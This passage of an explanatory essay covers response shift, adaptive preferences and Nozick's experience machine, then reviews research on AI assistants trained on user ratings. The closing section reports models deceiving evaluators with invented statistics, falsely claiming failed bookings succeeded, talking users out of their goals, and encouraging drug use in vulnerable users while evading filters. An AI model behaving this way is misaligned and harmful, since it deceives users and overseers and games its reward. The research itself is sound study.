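But if they had become more tolerant on all four items, all four averages would have stayed the same and the model would have shown no change in fatigue. The method works only if most of the items are stable, so it fails when someone's whole outlook has shifted. It also describes groups, so if half the patients become 10 points stricter and the other half 10 points more lenient, the average stays the same.

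A changed item does not prove that a standard has changed, either. Sébille and colleagues imagine patients whose ratings of their most acute pain fall while their pain in general stays about the same. They may have adapted or taken painkillers that work only on acute pain. The model cannot separate these explanations, but checking the patients' prescriptions might.

### How often researchers find response shift

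*Response shift results of quantitative research using patient-reported outcome measures* (Sawatzky, Sajobi and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 150 studies published before 2021. Of these, 130 (87 per cent) reported at least one response shift, but the studies found only 793 (16 per cent) of the 4,868 separate effects they looked for.

The rates differ because a study counts as positive if any of its tests does, and the average study looked for about 32 effects. If nobody's standards had moved, and the tests were independent with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm each, the chance of at least one false alarm in 32 tests would be 1 − 0.95³², or 81 per cent. The 87 per cent rate for studies is therefore very weak evidence that standards moved. The 16 per cent rate for individual effects is better evidence that some of the shifts are real, because it is about three times the assumed false-alarm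 rate, although the studies used different criteria and some used no statistical test.

The overall rate also depends on the mix of methods. Studies using the then-test found 39 per cent of the 1,004 effects they looked for. Those that used models like the one above to test whether a questionnaire's structure had changed found under 8 per cent of 3,139. For reprioritization and reconceptualization, these models found under 4 per cent, which is no more than false alarms could produce at the 5 per cent level. A single questionnaire contains many values of τ and λ to test, so these models supply almost two thirds of all the effects looked for in the review and pull the overall rate down. Sawatzky and colleagues warn against comparing the methods' rates directly.

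They also collected the sizes of the shifts where they could. Most of the median sizes for recalibration were between 0.20 and 0.30 standard deviations, and those for reprioritization and reconceptualization rarely exceeded 0.15. On a fatigue scale with a standard deviation of 20 points, recalibration would typically be 4 to 6 points. A shift that small could still hide most of the benefit of a treatment that reduces fatigue by 5 points.

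Even these figures may be a little high. Sawatzky and colleagues ignored the direction of each shift, so chance variation up or down adds to the median instead of cancelling out. In a study of 50 people where the true shift was zero, half of the estimates would be more than about 0.1 from zero. The median was 0.26 in studies with fewer than 57 people, but still 0.20 in the largest studies, with more than 411 people, where chance adds very little.

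A small average change can hide large changes in a few people. In studies that classified individual patients, results vary widely. The share whose priorities or definitions had shifted was 68 per cent with methods in which patients named the areas important to them, and 15 per cent with regression methods. Sawatzky and colleagues conclude that researchers should now ask who experiences response shift and in what circumstances.

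*Does Recalibration Response Shift Alter Perceived Treatment Effects in Patient-Reported Outcomes* partly addresses the second question. This recent study followed people recovering from knee-ligament surgery for one and two years and found that recalibration mainly affected comparisons of the same patient over time. It also suggests that shifts are more likely over longer intervals. It cites an earlier trial of more than 300 patients in which scores from before surgery and from two weeks later agreed very well.

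A comparison group can remove much of the difficulty if standards shift equally in both groups. Suppose two groups of patients receive different treatments and everybody's scale moves by 15 points over the year. The before-and-after change is wrong by 15 points in each group, but the difference between the groups is still right. This fails if the treatment changes people's standards, as Howard and colleagues thought their programme had, because the shift is then larger in one group.

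### Asking for the standard itself

Most of these methods infer a change of standard from ratings of something else, but a judge can also ask about D directly. In the "ideal-scale approach", people complete the same questionnaire twice in one sitting, once for how they are and once for how they would like to be, and do so again later. If a patient wanted her fatigue to be no more than 20 before treatment and now says 35, her standard seems to have dropped. But she may also be using the scale differently, so a vignette is a useful check.

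Interviewers can ask still more directly. Sébille and colleagues suggest asking whether a "good day" means something different now, and whether some things have become more or less important. *Response shifting*, a recent synthesis of 14 interview-based studies, found evidence of recalibration in ten of them. Some patients compared themselves with people in worse health, whom they knew or imagined. Others lowered their expectations to avoid disappointment if their health did not improve much. The second group seem to have changed what they would settle for, not just how they filled in forms. However, asking about change may prompt people to find some, and people whose standards have drifted slowly may not know it.

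Physical units make the answers easier to compare. The bank customers Katz and Martin interviewed gave a reasonable wait in minutes, and a minute stays the same length if someone becomes more patient. The landlord can ask his tenant every few months how many seconds she would accept, without showing her the current figure or her previous answer. For fatigue, a judge could ask how many flights of stairs the patient wants to be able to climb without resting. If she said four before her treatment and says one now, the meaning of the scale is unlikely to have changed. The judge should then ask whether she would still choose four if she thought it was possible, because she may want it as much as ever but no longer expect it.

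## Deciding which ways of closing the gap count as a solution

A judge who has made these measurements may know exactly why the tenant stopped complaining, but he still has to decide whether to call her problem solved. The mirrors may have made a slow lift seem faster, or she may have come to accept a two-minute wait.

Some people would count any of the three changes as a solution, and others only a change in the world. The Stoics recommended changing one's desires before trying to change anything else. On a fourth view, whether a change counts depends on how it came about, so an honest explanation may count where a threat does not, even if both leave the tenant content with the lift. Most of the arguments come from philosophers asking a broader question, what makes a life go well for the person living it.

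### If any route counts

Under Gause and Weinberg's definition, the problem was the gap between what the tenant wanted and what the tenant perceived. That gap has closed, so the problem is gone. Someone who objects that the lifts are still slow must be talking about a different problem, perhaps their own.

Mental-state theories of well-being offer a deeper reason for this answer. They hold that only experiences, as they feel from the inside, can in themselves make a life better or worse for the person living it. The best-known version is hedonism, on which only pleasure and pain count. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* points out that hedonists can agree that events in the world, such as winning a Nobel Prize, improve someone's life, but only because of effects such as pleasure. In a version closer to Gause and Weinberg's definition, a life goes better when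 the person believes she is getting what she wants.

These theories support the mirrors less than they seem to. Suppose the tenant takes the lift four times a day, 250 days a year, and waits 30 seconds longer each time than she realises. She loses more than eight hours a year. If she would have enjoyed those hours more elsewhere, a hedonist will count the loss, even though she never notices it. A hedonist would also want the tenant with the faulty boiler to find out about the gas. So a judge who accepts any way of closing the gap still has to consider what the owner will experience afterwards.

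A deception that never reduces its victim's pleasure is harder for these theories to account for. The philosopher Shelly Kagan imagined a businessman who is happy because his family loves him and his colleagues respect him, and another whose life feels exactly the same but whose family and colleagues are all deceiving him for their own gain. A hedonist has to say that the two lives are equally good for the men living them, and most people find this hard to believe. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer suspect that moral judgements distort such comparisons. A life in the real world may do more for other people, which makes it morally better but not necessarily better for the person living it.

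### If only a change in the world counts

Robert Nozick's "experience machine", from his 1974 book *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, is the most famous argument against mental-state theories. The machine can give you any experience you like. You would think you were writing a great novel or making a friend while you floated in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain. In his 1989 version, you would enter for life and forget that you had. Everyone else could have a machine too, so you wouldn't need to stay outside to help them. Nozick expected most readers to refuse, and concluded that we care about more than how our lives feel.

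In this notation, the machine leaves W unchanged and shifts b by whatever amount closes the gap. If it is right to refuse the machine, then closing a gap by illusion leaves out something that matters.

Many philosophers hold that a desire is a desire for something to be true. On the standard desire-satisfaction theory, a person gets what she wants only if the thing she wants actually happens. A tenant who wants to wait no more than 60 seconds but waits 90 has not got what she wanted, even if she thinks she waited only 60.

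This theory does not always favour faster lifts, though, because some tenants may mind only the boredom. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a similar difficulty about the minority who would like to enter the machine, since on this theory their lives would go better inside it. The theory also doesn't settle whether changing a desire counts as a solution. A tenant who comes to accept a two-minute wait has what she wants now, but never got what she wanted last year. Someone who holds the theory has to decide which want the judge should use.

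Nozick's argument also depends on why people refuse the machine. Most people's preference for reality would not by itself prove that it is better for them, just as a widespread love of money does not prove that everyone should want to be rich. In the stronger version of the argument, the best explanation for why so many people care about reality for its own sake is that it is worth caring about. Experiments over the past two decades have tested whether people refuse for other reasons.

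### What people choose when offered the machine

For *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2013) had first-year students in New Zealand each read one of several scenarios. Of the 79 who read Nozick's original, 66 preferred reality to the machine. But about a third of those who refused the machine gave reasons that Nozick had ruled out, such as the worry that it might break down.

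The philosopher Felipe De Brigard had already reversed the choice. In his scenario, as retold in The Chronicle of Higher Education, a man tells you that your whole life has been a computer program and offers to unplug you. If people simply valued reality, most should accept. Only 54 per cent did when De Brigard did not describe the life outside. Half accepted when it was life as a millionaire in Monaco, and 13 per cent accepted when it was life in a maximum-security prison.

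De Brigard attributed this partly to status quo bias, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are. It would make people choose to stay where they think they already are, whether in reality or in the machine. But status quo bias alone can't explain why the answers differed so much between the prison and Monaco versions, where the status quo was the same. Pleasure evidently mattered too. Each group had only about 24 students, so a result of 50 per cent has a margin of error of about 20 points. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the 13 per cent figure without mentioning the prison, which makes the reversal look more dramatic than it was.

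Weijers tried to remove the status quo from the choice between reality and the machine. In his scenario, a stranger called Boris has spent half his life in each, without noticing the switches, and must choose one for good. Nearly all his best experiences happened in the machine. About 55 per cent of the students said the machine would be better for him, compared with 16 per cent who would enter Nozick's machine themselves.

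Weijers's figures support crediting only part of the 40-point difference to status quo bias, although he had earlier argued in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments* that the bias best explains why people stay in reality. *There's No Place Like Home* (Weijers, 2019) divides the difference into 16 points from removing irrelevant details, 12 from asking about a stranger instead of oneself, and 12 from splitting the stranger's past between reality and the machine. Only the last 12 points come directly from neutralising the status quo. Asking about a stranger may also have reduced the bias, since people are presumably less attached to a stranger's life than to their own.

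Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, noticed a different flaw. Boris would enjoy life far more in the machine, so someone who values both reality and pleasure might still send him there. Rowland rewrote the scenario so that Boris would be equally happy either way, and put it to 81 people recruited online. Seventy-three chose reality for him.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this study as badly flawed because Rowland didn't let people answer that the two lives were equally good, which is the answer a hedonist would want to give. But Rowland asked people to explain their choices, and only one of the 73 said the choice made no difference. People with no preference should also have split roughly evenly between the two boxes, but the participants did not.

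Rowland's version is good for detecting whether people value reality at all, but it doesn't measure how much they would give up for it. If people can choose reality without losing any pleasure, anyone who thinks it might matter even slightly has a reason to choose it.

| Choice | Life in the machine compared with life outside | Chose reality |
|---|---|---|
| Nozick's machine, for oneself | Any experiences you like | 84% |
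| De Brigard, undescribed life outside | Outside not described | 54% |
| De Brigard, Monaco outside | Probably less pleasant | 50% |
| De Brigard, prison outside | Much more pleasant | 13% |
| Weijers, for Boris | Much more pleasant | About 45% |
| Rowland, for Boris | Equally pleasant | 90% |

The philosopher Basil Smith objected to calling people's attachment to their present lives a bias, because leaving that life means losing particular friends and places, and it can be rational to hold on to them. Weijers later tested part of this idea. He offered 140 people a machine that would give them pleasant experiences with enhanced copies of everyone they liked, and 42 per cent thought they should accept. He told another 101 people that all their family and friends had already entered machines of their own and would never be in contact again, and 68 per cent of them thought they should accept.

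Weijers concluded that people matter more than reality does. But the machine offered copies of friends in both versions, so participants could have the experience of friendship either way. If they were more willing to enter once their actual friends had gone, many of them had been refusing because of those friends, who are part of the world outside. This supports Nozick's claim that we care about more than experience, although it suggests that we care about other people rather than reality in general. Some participants may also have felt that abandoning their families would be wrong, even though Weijers had asked them to ignore the effects on others.

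In *Reality Doesn't Matter*, De Brigard (2025) added risk aversion as another possible reason for refusing. None of these explanations accounts for every result. People will often trade reality for enough extra pleasure, but when the pleasure is equal they strongly prefer reality. So most tenants would probably choose faster lifts over equally pleasant mirrors, while some would take the mirrors if they made the wait much more enjoyable than a quick ride.

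It may also matter whether a remedy changes feelings or beliefs. When Hindriks and Douven replaced Nozick's experience machine with a pill that made people feel better without altering how they perceived the world, 53 per cent were willing to take the pill, compared with 29 per cent who were willing to use the machine. A pill is also less strange than a tank, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the pill's leaving perception accurate. Still, the result suggests that tenants would object less to mirrors that entertained them than to a lobby clock that ran slow.

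### If changing one's desires comes first

Epictetus, a Stoic philosopher who had been a slave, began his *Handbook* by separating what is up to us, such as our judgements and desires, from what is not, such as our health, property and reputation. He advised his readers to wish for things to happen as they do, rather than demand that things happen as they wish. If they did, D would change to match the world as it already was, and no gap could open.

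Descartes made something similar his third maxim in the *Discourse on the Method* (1637): he would try to change his desires rather than the order of the world. He argued that we can learn not to want health when we are ill, just as we don't want wings. He admitted that this takes long practice.

On this view, changing what we want is a solution and not just a consolation for failing to get it, because wants that depend on the world keep producing problems however many we solve. The landlord may refuse to fix the lifts, or a new motor may break, but neither is a problem for a tenant who does not mind waiting.

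The danger, which Sharot also saw in habituation, is that people will put up with things they could have changed. Descartes's maxim partly answers this, because he applied it to what remains after we have done our best. By that standard, the tenant should first write to the landlord. In Epictetus's terms, writing the letter is up to her, but the landlord's reply is not.

This leaves her to judge when she has done enough, and she may be wrong about what is possible. If the mirrors were a real remedy, the tenants in Ackoff's story would have stopped too early had they accepted the engineers' verdict. The maxim is also advice for people about their own desires. A landlord who quotes Epictetus to his tenants has not shown that he has done his best, and he would profit if they agreed.

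### When patients give up hope

Surgeons sometimes bring part of the bowel out through an opening in the abdomen, so that waste collects in a bag. They can reverse some of these operations but not others. In *Happily Hopeless* (2009), Smith, Loewenstein and colleagues used this difference to examine whether hope makes it harder to adapt. They surveyed 41 patients who said their operation was reversible and 30 who said it was permanent, at one week, one month and six months after they left hospital.

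The patients rated their agreement with statements such as "In most ways my life is close to my ideal". They also placed themselves on a ladder from 0, the worst possible life for them, to 10, the best.

| Measure | Operation | One week | Six months | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life satisfaction (1–7) | Permanent | 4.06 | 4.52 | +0.46 |
| Life satisfaction (1–7) | Reversible | 4.44 | 3.95 | −0.49 |
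| Ladder (0–10) | Permanent | 5.57 | 6.89 | +1.32 |
| Ladder (0–10) | Reversible | 5.80 | 5.29 | −0.51 |

The patients with reversible operations had better prospects but ended up less satisfied than those with permanent ones. The declines in the reversible group could be due to chance, so the safer conclusion is that patients with permanent operations improved while the others did not. Symptoms don't seem to explain the difference, because they bothered both groups a little more over time, to about the same extent.

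Smith and colleagues suggest several explanations. People may avoid the painful work of accepting a loss until they have to, or may not want to spend effort adapting to something temporary. They may also find it harder to make sense of an unsettled situation. Or the better life they expect may remind them of what is wrong with the present one, in which case hope keeps D high and the gap open.

The researchers could not assign operations at random, though they point out that whether an operation is reversible depends mostly on anatomy. They adjusted for sex, symptoms and the reason for the operation, since more of the patients whose operations were permanent had cancer. Many patients dropped out, but the pattern was the same among the 33 who gave usable answers at both one week and six months.

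The comparison at six months may also be biased by which patients remained in it. By then, 13 patients with reversible operations had had them reversed, and the researchers excluded their later scores. The 14 who remained may have included people whose second operation had been delayed, and they may have been unhappy about the delay. Checking only those who answered at both times doesn't solve this, because it selects the same 14 people. So the study can't fully separate the effect of hoping from the effect of waiting longer than one had hoped.

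The top rung of the ladder is the best possible life for the person answering, and her idea of that life may change when she learns that her operation is permanent. Suppose her present life is worth 50 points on a fixed scale. When she thought the best life open to her was worth 100, she would have put herself on rung 5. If she now thinks the best is worth 75, she will put herself between rungs 6 and 7, even though her life has not improved.

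### The disability paradox

In 1999 Albrecht and Devlieger used the phrase "disability paradox" to describe how people with disabilities report a much better quality of life than others would expect. One reading is that they have adapted, so their lives really are going better than outsiders imagine. The other is that their standard has changed, and they now call a life good that they would once have called poor.

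"Real adaptation" can include changes in the world. *Psychosocial effects and quality of life after stoma surgery* quotes a patient who spends three days a week at courses in painting, jewellery and making leather bags. Her body hasn't recovered, but she may have improved W if W is how her days go. Other patients in the review came to see the stoma bag as something they had to live with to survive, which sounds more like a change in what they would accept.

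Changes in people's standards seem to be common but usually small. *The Role of Response-Shift in Studies Assessing Quality of Life Outcomes* (Ilie, Bradfield and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 35 studies of cancer patients, 34 of which reported some response shift. Of the 17 that gave its size, 12 found negligible or small effects, four found medium ones and one found a large one. Shifts of this size are unlikely to account for the whole paradox. But most of these studies followed patients for only a few months, so they could have missed changes that took years.

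Not everyone adapts. In *After Adversity Strikes* (Peeters, Smith and colleagues, 2012), people with new disabilities expected to improve significantly on all three measures of well-being, but later reported little improvement. This counts against the idea that ratings rise automatically as people get used to misfortune, whether because their lives improve or because their standards fall. In *Self-management experience in adults with colostomies due to colorectal cancer*, patients described living with a colostomy as endurable but not as something they got used to. If D is the worst state a person will put up with, "endurable" may mean that the gap has closed, yet most of these patients would presumably still welcome a cure.

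The two readings lead to different decisions. If patients have adapted, a hospital that ignores their reports may undervalue their lives or press unnecessary treatments on them. If patients have only changed the standard by which they rate their lives, a hospital that relies on their reports may withhold treatments that would help. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure patients' mood from moment to moment. Asking patients at random times of day how they feel would help distinguish the two readings, because these answers depend less on what a patient thinks her best possible life would be.

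### How the want came about

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster discussed the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. If the fox believes something false about the grapes, his perception has changed. If he knows how they would taste but no longer likes grapes of that kind, his desire has changed. Elster was interested in the change of desire, which philosophers call an adaptive preference because the desire has adapted to the available options.

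Elster contrasted this with deliberately shaping one's own character. A pupil of Epictetus may also stop wanting grapes he can't have, but he has decided to work on his desires. The fox stops wanting them without choosing to or noticing that he has. For Elster, this makes the fox's new preference a poor guide to what would be good for him, even if he is just as content as the pupil.

Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum have raised a related worry about severely deprived people. A woman who has never had a chance at an education may say she doesn't want one. If a government counts only unsatisfied wants, it will conclude that it owes the least to people whose deprivation has most lowered their expectations. On this view, her contentment doesn't show that the lack of schools has been dealt with.

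Anyone who rejected every preference that had adapted to circumstances would have few left to respect, because almost all preferences adapt this way. People love the food they grew up with and become devoted to careers they entered because others were closed to them. Suppose an athlete realises she will never play professionally, takes up coaching, and after a few years would not want to do anything else. Her preference has adapted to her options, but nothing is obviously wrong with it.

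A defender of such preferences can ask whether the people who hold them endorse them on reflection. The coach may know that she would never have considered coaching if she had been faster, and still be glad that she coaches. This test doesn't condemn a want merely for its origin, and it leaves the final judgment to the person who has the want. But the pressures that produced a want can also produce the endorsement, as with the woman who has always heard that education is not for people like her. And if we count only endorsements based on full information about every alternative, nobody's will qualify.

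A more practical test is whether a person still wants the same thing after learning how the want arose and no longer having to fear the consequences of wanting more. The judge could tell the tenant that a faster motor would fit the shaft, give her a secure lease and then ask again how long she is willing to wait. If she now says 60 seconds, her acceptance of two minutes depended on the landlord's pressure or on her ignorance. The coach's case needs more care because she might accept a professional contract if a team offered one. That would show that she still likes playing, but not that her love of coaching was a mistake.

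People judge some changes in opposite ways before and after they happen. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Bob objects beforehand to becoming a conspiracy theorist but approves afterwards. Similarly, a parent may be unable to imagine having chosen a childless life that once looked attractive. Neither the earlier judgment nor the later one automatically deserves priority. Afterwards, the person knows what the new life is like, but may approve of it only because the change has already happened.

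### Questions a judge can ask

A judge who already knows which route the owner took can ask five questions based on these arguments. The table applies them to two cases. In the first, mirrors have closed the gap for the tenant with the 90-second wait. In the second, a patient with a permanent colostomy has come to terms with it after her surgeon explained the operation honestly.

| Question | Tenant with mirrors | Patient with a permanent colostomy |
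|---|---|---|
| Has the owner's perception become more accurate? | No. She used to overestimate the wait by 30 seconds and now underestimates it by 30 | Yes, if she was unsure before whether surgeons could reverse it |
| Did she form her new want with full information? | Her want has not changed | Largely, though she can't have known in advance how it would feel to live with a bag |
| Who caused the change, and who gains? | The landlord, who saves the price of a motor. The tenant gets a more pleasant wait | Illness and surgery forced it on her, and she gains most from acceptance |
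| Does she endorse it from both before and after? | We would have to tell her the actual wait and ask | She may wish she had never needed the bag, but still be glad to have accepted it |
| Can anyone undo it? | Yes, by taking down the mirrors or lending her a stopwatch | Nobody can reverse the operation, though her acceptance could fade |

Inaccuracy is a less clear objection to the mirrors than one might expect, because they change the direction of the tenant's error but not its size. She used to exaggerate a real excess of 30 seconds, and now she doesn't notice it. If she cares about the actual wait, the second error is worse for her, because it stops her from asking for a repair.

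The answer to the fourth question depends on what the judge asks the owner to endorse. Before the operation, almost any patient would have preferred a reversible colostomy to a permanent one. We can infer from this that she didn't want the permanent bag, but not whether she would have wanted to come to accept it if she had to have one. Similarly, the judge should ask the tenant separately about keeping the mirrors and about leaving the old motor as it is, because she might agree to the first but not the second.

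If someone gains from a change, that is a reason for suspicion, but it doesn't settle whether the change counts as a solution. The landlord would profit from saying that the lifts are as fast as the building allows even if it were true. A hospital may save money when patients stop asking for help, even if their acceptance is genuine. When the person who caused the change also benefits from it, whoever is judging it should get the answers to the other questions from someone else.

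People who hold the four general answers would also judge these cases differently. Someone who accepts any route would call both problems solved, as long as no worse experience follows. Someone who insists on changing the world would reject the mirrors if the tenant cares about the actual minutes, and would say that the patient still has her problem but has learned to live with it. A Stoic would approve of the patient, but not of a tenant who is content only because she is mistaken. Someone who looks at how the change came about would count the patient's acceptance if she reached it freely, and might count the mirrors if the landlord admits what they do and the tenant still prefers them.

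The last question, about reversibility, gives the opposite answer from most of the others. The mirrors are easy to undo and the colostomy is not, so a judge who cared most about reversibility would accept a concealed delay and reject a peace of mind that the patient endorses, which seems backwards. Reversibility is more useful for deciding how cautious to be when the other answers are uncertain. If the judge wrongly accepts the mirrors, the landlord can still buy a motor next year, but the tenant will not get back the time she spends waiting until then.

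## What AI systems do when they are scored on the user's verdict

Training gives AI assistants much the same incentive as the contractor whom the landlord scores on the tenant's report. An assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude runs on a language model, which first learns to predict text by training on a very large collection of it. In a later stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare the model's answers. A second program, the reward model, learns to predict these judgments, and training then adjusts the language model to give answers that the reward model scores higher.

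In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) distinguish three quantities that can be confused in this process: what the developer wants, such as correct answers; the rating that a person with limited time gives; and the reward model's prediction of that rating. Training directly raises only the predicted rating. The actual rating also rises if the prediction is accurate, and correctness improves with it if raters can recognise correct answers.

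A rating comes close to an outcome-only objective. A satisfied user may press thumbs-up whether the assistant solved her problem, convinced her that it had, or talked her out of wanting a solution. But a rater can mark an answer down if she notices a trick, and developers also use other scores, such as automatic tests for code. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) note in *Who's in Charge?* that training now often includes artificial examples based on written principles, although human feedback is still central.

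Who gives the rating also matters. A paid rater usually judges an answer to somebody else's question, and the model has no information about her, so it can learn only the tricks that work on raters in general. A user rates answers to her own questions, and her messages may reveal what would please her in particular.

### Wrong answers that evaluators approved

Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF makes people worse at judging a model's work. In one task, a model read a story, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer. In the other task, a model wrote programs to solve algorithmic problems. Ten students who knew the programming language had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it. The evaluators did not know whether the work came from before or after RLHF.

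| Task | Rise in approval | Wrong answers approved before RLHF | Wrong answers approved after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, with a reward model made for the task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, with a general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The share of correct answers barely changed in any of the three cases. The last two columns cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the evaluators were not simply seeing easier-to-spot mistakes before training.

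The evaluators spent slightly longer on the later programs, 558 seconds on average compared with 540, and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they weren't making less effort. But the training had rewarded any program that passed the two easiest available tests, which stood in for the simple tests that people write. Afterwards, some faulty programs passed all three to five of the tests an evaluator wrote. The programs had also become harder to read, so evaluators depended more on those tests. In the reading task, the model defended wrong answers with invented statistics and more consistent arguments. Approval rose because the evaluators' perception of the work became less accurate, while its quality stayed the same.

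The reading experiment has a serious weakness, however. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the code and found that during training it cut the stories off very early in the text. When they had another model check the remaining text, it found too little to answer 86 to 88 per cent of the questions. The reward model was given none of the story. So the language model usually could not work out the right answer, and the reward model could not recognise it. Wen's team replied that limited information is a realistic feature of human evaluation.

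Chandna and colleagues then gave the full story to both programs, switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training, whereas in the original experiment it had gone from about 52 to about 50. Their reward model had learned from ordinary people's preferences between chatbot answers, so this is direct evidence that training on ratings can produce real improvement. But they repeated only one of the three cases and did not recruit people to judge the results, so we don't know how convincing the 28 per cent of answers that were wrong would have been.

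They also tried the newer model with the shortened stories. Accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, and they concluded that "reward hacking", or exploiting flaws in a score, had disappeared. That conclusion depends on defining reward hacking as a fall in accuracy. A model that earns higher ratings while its accuracy stays at chance has still improved the user's verdict without improving its answers.

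The two experiments fit the earlier argument about how much effort each option takes. A model without access to the story can't reliably answer correctly, however much effort it puts in, so persuasion is the remaining way to earn a high rating. Once it has the story, answering correctly is a good way to earn that rating, just as the contractor will repair the lifts if they only need a new wire.

### Talking users out of what they asked for

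In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models directly on the approval of users played by other language models. In one set-up, a user asked the assistant to book something, such as a flight. The booking tool returned an error that the user could not see, and the user tended to give a thumbs-down if the assistant admitted the error.

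The trained model often told users that the booking had succeeded. A user who believes this has no problem by Gause and Weinberg's definition until she gets to the airport and finds she has no ticket. The model also learned to cast doubt on the trip, for example by asking whether she was sure about going to New York in this weather. If she decides to stay home, she no longer wants a ticket, and the problem goes away through a change in desire.

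The researchers then had another model remove conversations with harmful behaviour from the training data. In the booking task, this stopped the trained model from learning to change users' perception by lying about bookings. Instead, it learned to change their desire by steering them away from booking, which was still an easy way to get a good rating and which the filter was worse at recognising.

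In another set-up, users told a chatbot therapist about temptations such as drug use. The researchers described some users as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and had them reward encouragement. Even when only 2 per cent of users were like this, the trained model learned to encourage them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. A judge who read 20 random conversations would have a 67 per cent chance of missing these users (0.98²⁰), and one who read 100 would still have a 13 per cent chance. Standard tests for toxic language and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) showed no difference between this model and the original.

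The feedback in these experiments came from simulated users, and the researchers decided in advance that some of them would reward harmful replies. The results therefore show what training can produce if such users exist, but not how common such users are. The behaviour also appeared in several sizes of a second model family.

### What people approve of in real conversations

Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations between real users and Claude. Software summarised and rated the conversations so that the researchers did not have to read them. Some of the team work at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

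The researchers looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. In their example, someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant might convince her that the forest is only degraded scrubland. It might pressure her, without her noticing, into ranking economic needs above the environment, although she values the environment more. Or it might draft a public comment for her that doesn't express her opinion. The false belief corresponds to the perception route and the change of values to the desire route. The comment commits her to something she doesn't believe, without changing what she perceives or wants.

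Severe potential for false beliefs was the most common of the severe forms. It appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000, or under 1,500 in the whole sample. Rates were higher when people discussed relationships, lifestyle or health. In some conversations, the assistant answered elaborate stories of persecution with "CONFIRMED". In others, it called someone the user knew "toxic" or "narcissistic" and said what to do about the relationship, without asking what mattered to the user.

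The researchers also found that, among conversations users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions got a thumbs-up more often than average. A high rating is therefore poor evidence that an assistant has left someone's perceptions and values intact.

Users may have valued the company, or other advice in the same conversation, rather than the distortion itself, and people who press rating buttons may differ from those who don't. The software also rated what a conversation could do to someone, because it rarely had evidence of what she believed or did afterwards. Some users who did report back regretted sending messages that the assistant had written, with comments such as "it wasn't me", and they might have rated the conversation lower a week later.

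The field data also do not show that training on ratings caused the behaviour. Sharma and colleagues examined this question more directly by testing a preference model, their name for a reward model, on artificial prompts. Its developers had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, yet it sometimes scored the answer with more potential for distortion higher. A language model trained on those scores would sometimes get a higher reward for the worse answer.

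Among conversations that users rated, the share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. Sharma and colleagues do not claim to know the cause. New versions of Claude came out around then, but the people sending feedback may also have changed, or come to trust the assistant more.

### When somebody tells the model to influence people

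Researchers who measure how far a model can move people's beliefs usually instruct it to try. Their experiments show what models can do, but not whether a model would do the same without being told to, because of how its developers had scored it.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) reports nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants discussed public policy, finance or health with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had a covert goal. The researchers told the model to use manipulative techniques with some participants, while with others they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive anyone. A control group read cards that were also one-sided, so the comparison shows what conversation adds to selective information.

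The model changed beliefs and behaviour, including decisions about money, but the results differed between subjects and countries. How often it used manipulative techniques did not consistently predict how successful it was.

Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, found something similar with 1,035 people who asked for everyday advice. Some talked to a version of GPT-4o with a hidden aim, such as making them more dependent on AI. Participants rated a related belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers applied four existing methods for detecting manipulation or persuasion to the transcripts, and none of the scores tracked how far people's beliefs had moved. Language models used to predict the movement directly did better, with correlations of about 0.3 to 0.5, but even a correlation of 0.5 accounts for only a quarter of the variation.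 Transcripts are therefore a poor substitute for asking people what they believe before and after.

The form of the question matters too. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025), 304 people used a slider from 0 to 100 per cent to show how far they believed or agreed with a statement, then read an AI-generated response and moved the slider again. The researchers controlled how detailed and confident the responses were, but didn't give the AI a hidden goal.

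They distinguish a belief switch, in which someone changes sides, from a belief shift, in which she becomes more or less sure. If a tenant goes from 60 to 90 per cent sure that her lift is fast enough, a yes-or-no question would record no change. Detailed responses in a moderately confident tone changed beliefs the most. Very confident responses also shifted beliefs but caused fewer switches. In surprisingly many cases, people moved away from the AI's position, often because they had misunderstood which side it was on.

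### Making the grader and the user want different things

Since July 2026, researchers have had a more direct way to test whether a model optimizes for its user's goals or for its score. The two are hard to tell apart because they usually lead to the same behavior. If a grader rewards correct programs and the user wants correct programs, a model that optimizes only for the grade will behave exactly like one that optimizes for the user's goals.

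Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separate them by giving a model false beliefs about what each party prefers. They train the model further on thousands of invented documents, including news articles, manuals and company memos, that describe these preferences as established facts. The documents never show an AI acting on the preferences, so the model can't simply copy the behaviour. The researchers keep the preferences out of the prompt because a capable model may recognise a test and choose the answer it thinks the testers want.

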